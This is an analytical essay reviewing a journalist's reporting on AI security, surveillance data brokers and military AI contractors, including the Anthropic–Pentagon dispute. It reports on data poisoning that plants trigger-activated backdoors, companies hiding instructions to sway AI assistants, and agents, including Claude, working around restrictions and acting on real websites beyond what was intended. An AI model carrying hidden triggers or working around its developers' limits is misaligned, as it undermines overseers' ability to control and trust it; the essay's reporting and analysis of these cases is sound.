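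Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and the leading commercial models are much larger than the ones tested. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour. But the number of bad examples also mattered more than their share when the team trained a model to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Ordinary tests can miss such behaviour because it appears only when the trigger is present. Bajak's broader warning, that a small amount of bad data can "wreak havoc" and is easy to overlook, has held up much better than his figure.

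### State hackers and Microsoft's defences

In February 2024 Bajak reported that Microsoft and its partner OpenAI had caught hackers working for four governments using their models:

- North Korean hackers researched foreign think tanks and produced text that was probably meant for phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get into people's accounts.
- Iran's Revolutionary Guard wrote phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a fake website, and studied how intruders avoid detection.
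- Russian military intelligence looked up satellite and radar technology that may have been relevant to the war in Ukraine.
- One Chinese group explored whether the models could help with its technical work, and another seemed to be testing them as a source of information on sensitive subjects and prominent people.

OpenAI said that GPT-4, its best model at the time, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for such work beyond what hackers could get from tools without AI. Bajak reported this and Microsoft's comment that the techniques were not particularly new, but he left out two points in the companies' favour. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) states that the research had found no significant attacks using the models and that a model had refused a Chinese group's requests for help with potentially malicious code.

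McGraw asked why Microsoft did not build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". Bajak introduced the complaint with a loaded word of his own, "hawking". Microsoft's announcement did promote a security product based on the same kind of AI.

Even a model that nobody could trick would have explained radar to the Russian hackers and drafted emails for the North Korean ones, because these are ordinary requests. To prevent this, a company has to know who its users are. Microsoft said it had disabled all the accounts involved. It promised to do the same to accounts used by other state hackers and criminal groups, to warn other AI providers and to tell the public what it found. It also argued that publicizing the hackers' early experiments would help defenders. These measures are reasonable, but they cover only models that a company runs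 on its own computers.

Bajak's strongest evidence against Microsoft's security promises came from an email breach unrelated to AI. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported on a Chinese break-in to the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. *Microsoft committed a ‘cascade of errors’* (Bajak, 2024) reports that the board called the break-in preventable and urged Microsoft to put off new cloud features until it had made substantial security improvements. Microsoft had also published a probable cause that it had not established, and it left the statement uncorrected for about six months.

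Microsoft replied that it faced well-funded state hackers who operate "without meaningful deterrence", and it acknowledged the need for "a new culture of engineering security". The board's findings give a reason to check the company's assurances, though they don't show that its AI models were insecure. Doubts about its cloud services continued. In *On Microsoft’s Lousy Cloud Security*, Schneier (2026) reposted an account of how federal reviewers had approved one of those services with a kind of "buyer beware" notice.

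By March 2026 the misuse was more serious. Microsoft reported that North Korean workers were using AI to get remote jobs at Western companies by inventing identities, altering their faces in photographs and disguising their voices in interviews. Another North Korean group had used AI agents to create fake company websites, set up servers and test malicious software. Microsoft had not yet seen hackers use agents on a large scale, and in most cases people still chose the targets. Microsoft again recommended a long list of its own products, so McGraw's complaint about its commercial interest still applies.

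The Chinese company Moonshot tried something closer to what McGraw wanted. It removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, The Next Web reported in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but general improvements in the model still left it far above its predecessor's 33. Moonshot later released the model for anyone to download, so the company cannot stop someone from using a private copy by closing their account.

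### Agents that exceed their permissions

Near the end of the DEF CON article, Bajak warned that start-ups with few security staff could release large numbers of poorly secured plug-ins and agents. He added, "Don't be surprised, researchers say, if one runs away with your address book."

Three years later, agents were causing trouble, but mostly for a different reason from the one he gave. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Anthropic reported the same month that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Both companies are among the largest in the industry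 and have plenty of security staff, and the incidents Anthropic described could happen without an attacker.

The article was more accurate about attacks. Florian Tramèr, one of the poisoning researchers, expected people to exploit weaknesses in AI systems for financial gain. In 2026 Microsoft found legitimate companies planting hidden instructions to make AI assistants favour their products. Tramèr's example was a job applicant who convinces a hiring system that nobody else is suitable, whereas the North Korean applicants used AI to deceive human recruiters.

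Bajak wrote little about the fear that people could lose control of AI altogether. Kevin Roose of the New York Times wrote about it repeatedly in 2023. That February he described a long conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. In May he reported that more than 350 AI executives, researchers and engineers had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bajak's article, published less than three months later, mentions the end of humanity only once, when it reports that a researcher got ChatGPT to give a recipe for it. Bajak presents this as a breach of the chatbot's rules.

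His beat is the most likely explanation for the omission. Cybersecurity reporters write about intruders and the companies that fail to keep them out, and in 2023 there was far more evidence of those than of models acting against their developers' wishes. The omission still matters because the 2026 incidents were more like what worried Roose's sources than like a break-in. They were minor compared with extinction, but the systems involved got around limits set by their own developers.

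## Private companies in surveillance and military AI

Bajak wrote with most conviction about the power technology companies gain by holding data about people. Companies can also gain power when a government depends on them for something it can't easily get elsewhere, or when they set the terms on which customers use their products. He discussed dependence and terms of use mainly in a book review about consumer technology. The clearest test of either kind of power in military AI came in 2026, after he had left AP.

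### Phone locations for sale

*‘Means of Control’ charts the disturbing rise of a secretive US surveillance* (Associated Press, 2024), Bajak's review of Byron Tau's book, opens with Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme that followed the attacks of September 2001. John Poindexter, a retired admiral, wanted to prevent further attacks by assembling huge databases on people and their movements. Opponents in Congress moved to cut off its funding, but Bajak writes that the collection "went underground" and that private contractors expanded it. He blames the lack of a federal privacy law. He writes that national security agencies have built a "creeping panopticon" from personal data, such as phone locations, that companies sell and governments can buy.

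The trade in phone locations works like this:

1. A data company pays the owner of a phone app to include a software development kit, a ready-made block of code. Bajak's example is Muslim prayer apps popular in the Middle East. The app's owner may not know what the code is really for.
2. Once a user lets the app see the phone's location, the code sends that location to the data company, usually with an advertising number that identifies the phone. The record has no name on it, but a phone that spends every night at one address is easy to match to a person.
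3. Brokers combine the records from many apps and sell access to them, sometimes through contractors that work closely with the government.
4. An agency buys access. It can then look up which phones were at a certain place, or follow one phone backwards through time.

Buying location data lets an agency avoid asking a court for a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled in Carpenter v. United States (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's past locations from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling covered data it bought. Bajak was cautious about the legality, writing that the industry had been eavesdropping on tens of millions of people "legally, it seems".

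He also included a case in the agencies' favour. In 2018 the Department of Homeland Security used phone locations from the company Venntel to find a drug tunnel under the border. He contrasted this with X-Mode, which had sold location data to the US military. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission banned X-Mode and its successor from selling people's locations without their explicit consent, because buyers could use the data to track visits to abortion clinics, places of worship and domestic abuse shelters.

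None of these brokers seems to have much leverage over the government. Bajak compares the companies' turnover to musical chairs, and an agency that loses one broker can buy from another. The CIA even paid to develop some of the tools. So the review is mostly about the state's power over people, which the companies make possible and help to hide. Its harshest criticism is of an arrangement that lets a business call its contracts trade secrets and an agency classify them.

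Tau later joined AP, and in November 2025 he and Garance Burke reported there on a similar system that tracks cars. The US Border Patrol was using cameras that read licence plates to monitor drivers far from the border, and an algorithm flagged journeys that looked suspicious. Agents could then ask local police to stop the car, and the police often gave a minor traffic offence as the reason. The Border Patrol ran some of the cameras itself and drew on others belonging to private companies, local police and the Drug Enforcement Administration. The agency said that it used plate readers to find threats and criminal networks, under strict rules. The consent that the FTC required of X-Mode would be little help here, because drivers can't legally remove a licence plate the way they can delete an app.

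In March 2021 hackers got into the cameras of Verkada, a Californian start-up, using a valid administrator login they had found online. For two days they could watch live video from hospitals, schools, factories and a jail. O'Brien and Bajak (2021), in *Security camera hack exposes dangers of mass surveillance*, explained that Verkada's software could also recognise faces and search for people by the colour of their clothes. The hackers said they could potentially access tens of thousands of cameras. Verkada's *March 9, 2021 Security Incident Report* counts 97 customers whose video or images they viewed. The two figures are compatible because one customer can have hundreds of cameras and the hackers didn't look through all of them.

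The phrase "dangers of mass surveillance" in that story came from the hackers, who said they wanted to draw attention to the problem. For that reason, and because Bajak shared the byline, the story shows less about his opinions than the Tau review does. But it does show that he was covering private surveillance three years before that review, and that he treated it partly as a security problem, since a single stolen login could give access to the video Verkada kept for its customers.

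### Products that are hard to leave

Bajak was even blunter about consumer technology. In *The Internet Con*, Cory Doctorow, a novelist and former digital rights activist, argued that the largest technology companies are beyond fixing and should be broken up. In his review, *Novelist and blogger Cory Doctorow pens a manual for destroying Big Tech*, Bajak (2023) called Facebook and Instagram "walled fiefdoms of surveillance capitalism" and complained of their "callous indifference" toward users whose accounts are closed by mistake. The book's publisher quotes the review as praise.

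In the book, Doctorow argues that people can't leave Facebook without losing touch with friends who stay, so the company can treat its users badly and still keep most of them. His remedy is interoperability, which would let people on one service exchange messages with people on another, including through connections that a rival builds without the first company's permission. Bajak, writing as a "grizzled tech journalist", remembered when this was normal. A program called Pidgin could manage accounts on Yahoo Messenger, AIM and Skype together.

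Bajak's view is sometimes difficult to tell from Doctorow's. The review states without attribution that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 "effectively criminalizes the invention of competing products". That is too broad, because the act forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted material, including software, and has a narrow exception for making programs work together. As Doctorow argued, companies such as printer makers have used the act to keep competitors out.

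The review is the best evidence that Bajak objected to concentrated corporate power as such, but it concerns printer ink, tractors and messaging apps and doesn't discuss AI or the military. An intelligence agency is also in a much better position than a Facebook user, because it has a large budget and can make suppliers compete.

### The CIA's unnamed suppliers

By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a generative AI tool built by the CIA. It writes summaries with notes on where the information came from, and analysts can then question a chatbot about the details. In *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*, Bajak (2024) asked Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer, which companies supplied the language models. Mulchandani would not say, but he told Bajak that the CIA was trying practically all the leading ones and "not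 tying our boat" to particular vendors, since each new release overtook the last.

If that was accurate, the CIA could replace any model maker without much difficulty. But outsiders could not check it without knowing who the suppliers were or how much work each one did. Bajak's question at least established that the CIA was keeping the names secret.

He missed the related question of whether Osiris could search commercial data on the movements of people's phones. Osiris works on unclassified material that is public or "commercially available", a category that included such data in the Tau review. Neither the interview nor the longer article he published three days later discusses this, though only about eleven weeks had passed since the review. A broker's database is most useful to an agency with enough analysts to go through it, and Mulchandani's main use for language models was summarising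 more material than people could read.

In the longer article, John Beieler, who led AI work at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, told Bajak that nobody could delete one piece of information from a large language model and guarantee that the model had forgotten it. A database keeps each person's record in a known place, but a language model learns by adjusting billions of numbers a little at a time, and traces of one document may be spread across many of them. Developers can train a new model without the document, which is expensive, or adjust the old one until it stops repeating the information, which doesn't prove that the information is gone. The FTC told X-Mode to destroy location data that the company had collected without consent. An order like that would be much harder to carry out if somebody had already trained a model on the data.

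Bajak's two examples of private suppliers were less open than Beieler. Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company, said it used more than 5,000 open-source data streams in 250 languages. "We can track people, we can track objects," its chief executive, Anshu Roy, told him. Primer AI advertised searches of Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and Discord that could identify "key people, organizations, locations", and it listed targeting among the uses of its technology. Bajak learned from documents posted online for military workshops that Primer's customers included two unnamed intelligence agencies. Its executives refused an interview, so his readers didn't find out what Primer meant by targeting or whether any customer used the technology for it.

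William Hartung of the Quincy Institute warned in the same article that careless use of AI could lead to unlawful surveillance or more civilian deaths. He cited earlier examples of oversold technology: the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam, the Star Wars missile shield of the 1980s and the "revolution in military affairs" of the 1990s and 2000s. He directed these warnings at the agencies, although companies had built and promoted much of that equipment.

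In a personal post in November 2025, Bajak praised AP's use of language models, though he may have been inclined to think well of former colleagues. The post suggests that the secrecy and haste described in the intelligence article bothered him more than the technology did.

### The forecast of Russia's invasion

Bajak wrote that Rhombus had used generative AI to forecast Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine "with 80% certainty" four months before it happened. The customer was an unnamed part of the US government. Bajak stated the forecast as fact, but in the next sentence he attributed a less impressive claim to the company, writing that Rhombus "says" it also warns customers about North Korean missile launches. The company is the most likely source for both claims.

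Even if Rhombus did make the forecast, it is little evidence of how good the system is. A forecaster is well calibrated if, over many forecasts, about 80 per cent of the events it gives an 80 per cent chance occur. One event can't show that, because a forecaster who gave 80 per cent to everything would also have been right about Ukraine.

The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and somebody who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

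- The Ukraine forecast alone scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, which is excellent.
- An 80 per cent warning about something that doesn't happen scores 0.8² = 0.64.
- If Rhombus had issued five such warnings and only Ukraine came true, its average would be (0.04 + 4 × 0.64) ÷ 5 = 0.52, or about twice as bad as answering 50 per cent every time.

Companies also choose which forecasts to publicize. Suppose a firm with no forecasting skill warned of ten unrelated crises, each with a one in five chance of happening. The chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, and the firm could advertise that forecast. A customer would need all of Rhombus's forecasts, including the ones that failed, with their dates and exact wording, to judge the company.

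The timing also makes the claim less remarkable. Four months before the invasion was late October 2021, when Russian troop movements had already alarmed American intelligence agencies. William Burns, the CIA director, flew to Moscow at the start of November to warn the Kremlin. A system that could produce the same warning from public data would still be useful, particularly to a government without spies or satellites. But Bajak didn't show whether Rhombus was ahead of the human analysts, and it would have been better to attribute the claim to the company.

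His account of an earlier Rhombus project has better support. In 2019 the company searched for people trading illegally in Chinese fentanyl and found twice as many companies and 400 per cent more people than human analysts alone. Brian Drake, who ran the project for the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Bajak it would have been impossible without AI. However, these numbers include "suspicious" commerce, and the article doesn't give the share of the additional people who turned out to have done anything wrong.

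### Palantir, Anduril and the other contractors

Bajak's article on the Replicator programme, which SecurityWeek republished, presents the best-known military AI companies mostly as capable suppliers. Palantir's software combines intelligence that NATO countries share with Ukraine. Anduril provides American forces with small helicopters and sensor towers. Shield AI makes a drone that scouts buildings without GPS or a remote pilot, and its chief technology officer expected to have a swarm of at least three aircraft ready within a year. C3 AI predicts maintenance needs for more than 2,600 Air Force aircraft.

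Software from C3 AI, a private company, also surveils federal employees to find "insider threats," but Bajak gives this only half a sentence. He mentions that Anduril and Shield AI each had hundreds of millions of dollars in venture capital, but doesn't ask whether the Pentagon might come to depend on them. Apart from his reporting on Microsoft's security failures, the two book reviews are the only evidence that concentrated corporate power is a theme of his work.

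Other reporters made the companies their subject. In February 2025 AP published an investigation by Michael Biesecker, Sam Mednick and Garance Burke into the Israeli military's use of American AI. Internal company figures they obtained showed that by March 2024 the military was using Microsoft and OpenAI technology nearly 200 times as much as just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. They also asked how errors by such systems might contribute to civilian deaths. Bajak had only a sales pitch to draw on when he described Primer's presentation at an Army conference days after the same attack, where its executives explained how the software separates fact from fiction online.

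The investigation also raised the issue of companies' terms for military use. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use in early 2024. Microsoft, by contrast, cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

In May 2025, NPR reported on a letter in which thirteen former Palantir employees condemned the company's work for the Trump administration and accused it of betraying its founding principles. The signatories had already left and may be unrepresentative, but their letter shows disagreement within a supplier about what it should sell, which Bajak's article does not cover.

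### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who sets the terms for the company's Claude models. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused a day early, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

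On the day of the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, which also kept other defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The government holds that elected leaders and the military decide how to fight, within the law. Todd Blanche, who headed the Justice Department, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In a memorandum, the Pentagon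 took this as a sign that the company might disable its software during an important operation.

Anthropic replied that the episode was a misunderstanding and that it has no remote "kill switch". It argued that Hegseth was punishing it for its views on AI safety. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon contradicted itself by calling Claude a danger while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months.

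Bajak's review bears on the dispute over the word "lawful". If agencies may legally buy the movements of millions of phones, a contract that permits every lawful use would let them analyse those movements with an AI model. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance could forbid something that Congress and the courts had not. The ban looks more like a useful safeguard if the law has fallen behind the technology, as Bajak plainly thought it had, and more like a private company overruling the law if it has not.

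On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside a separate designation under another law, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the main one by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives didn't matter. It reasoned that Anthropic trains every new version of Claude and so could change what the model will do, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had been "honest and upfront" about its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying the secretary and being called a security threat.

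Henderson's objection is hard to answer, because every AI company trains the new versions of its own models. Under the majority's reasoning, any supplier that openly enforces a limit the Pentagon dislikes could qualify as a risk. The Pentagon could have refused Anthropic's terms and bought elsewhere without labeling the company a risk, although its contractors might then have kept using Claude.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in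 three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon showed that it could replace Claude. Its order of 6 March allowed 180 days for removing Claude, until the start of September. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the removal came more than a month late. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the change had not affected operations and that the department was using models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Anthropic lost the customer by refusing its terms, but there is no sign that this changed what the military could do.

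Sankar had a reason to make the switch sound easy, because his company, Palantir, sells the Maven Smart System, where it happened. Claude had been one of the models users could choose from when building applications in the system. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, or about 14 seconds per strike. An army that relies on Palantir's software to plan at that speed will probably find the company much harder to replace than any of the models in its system.
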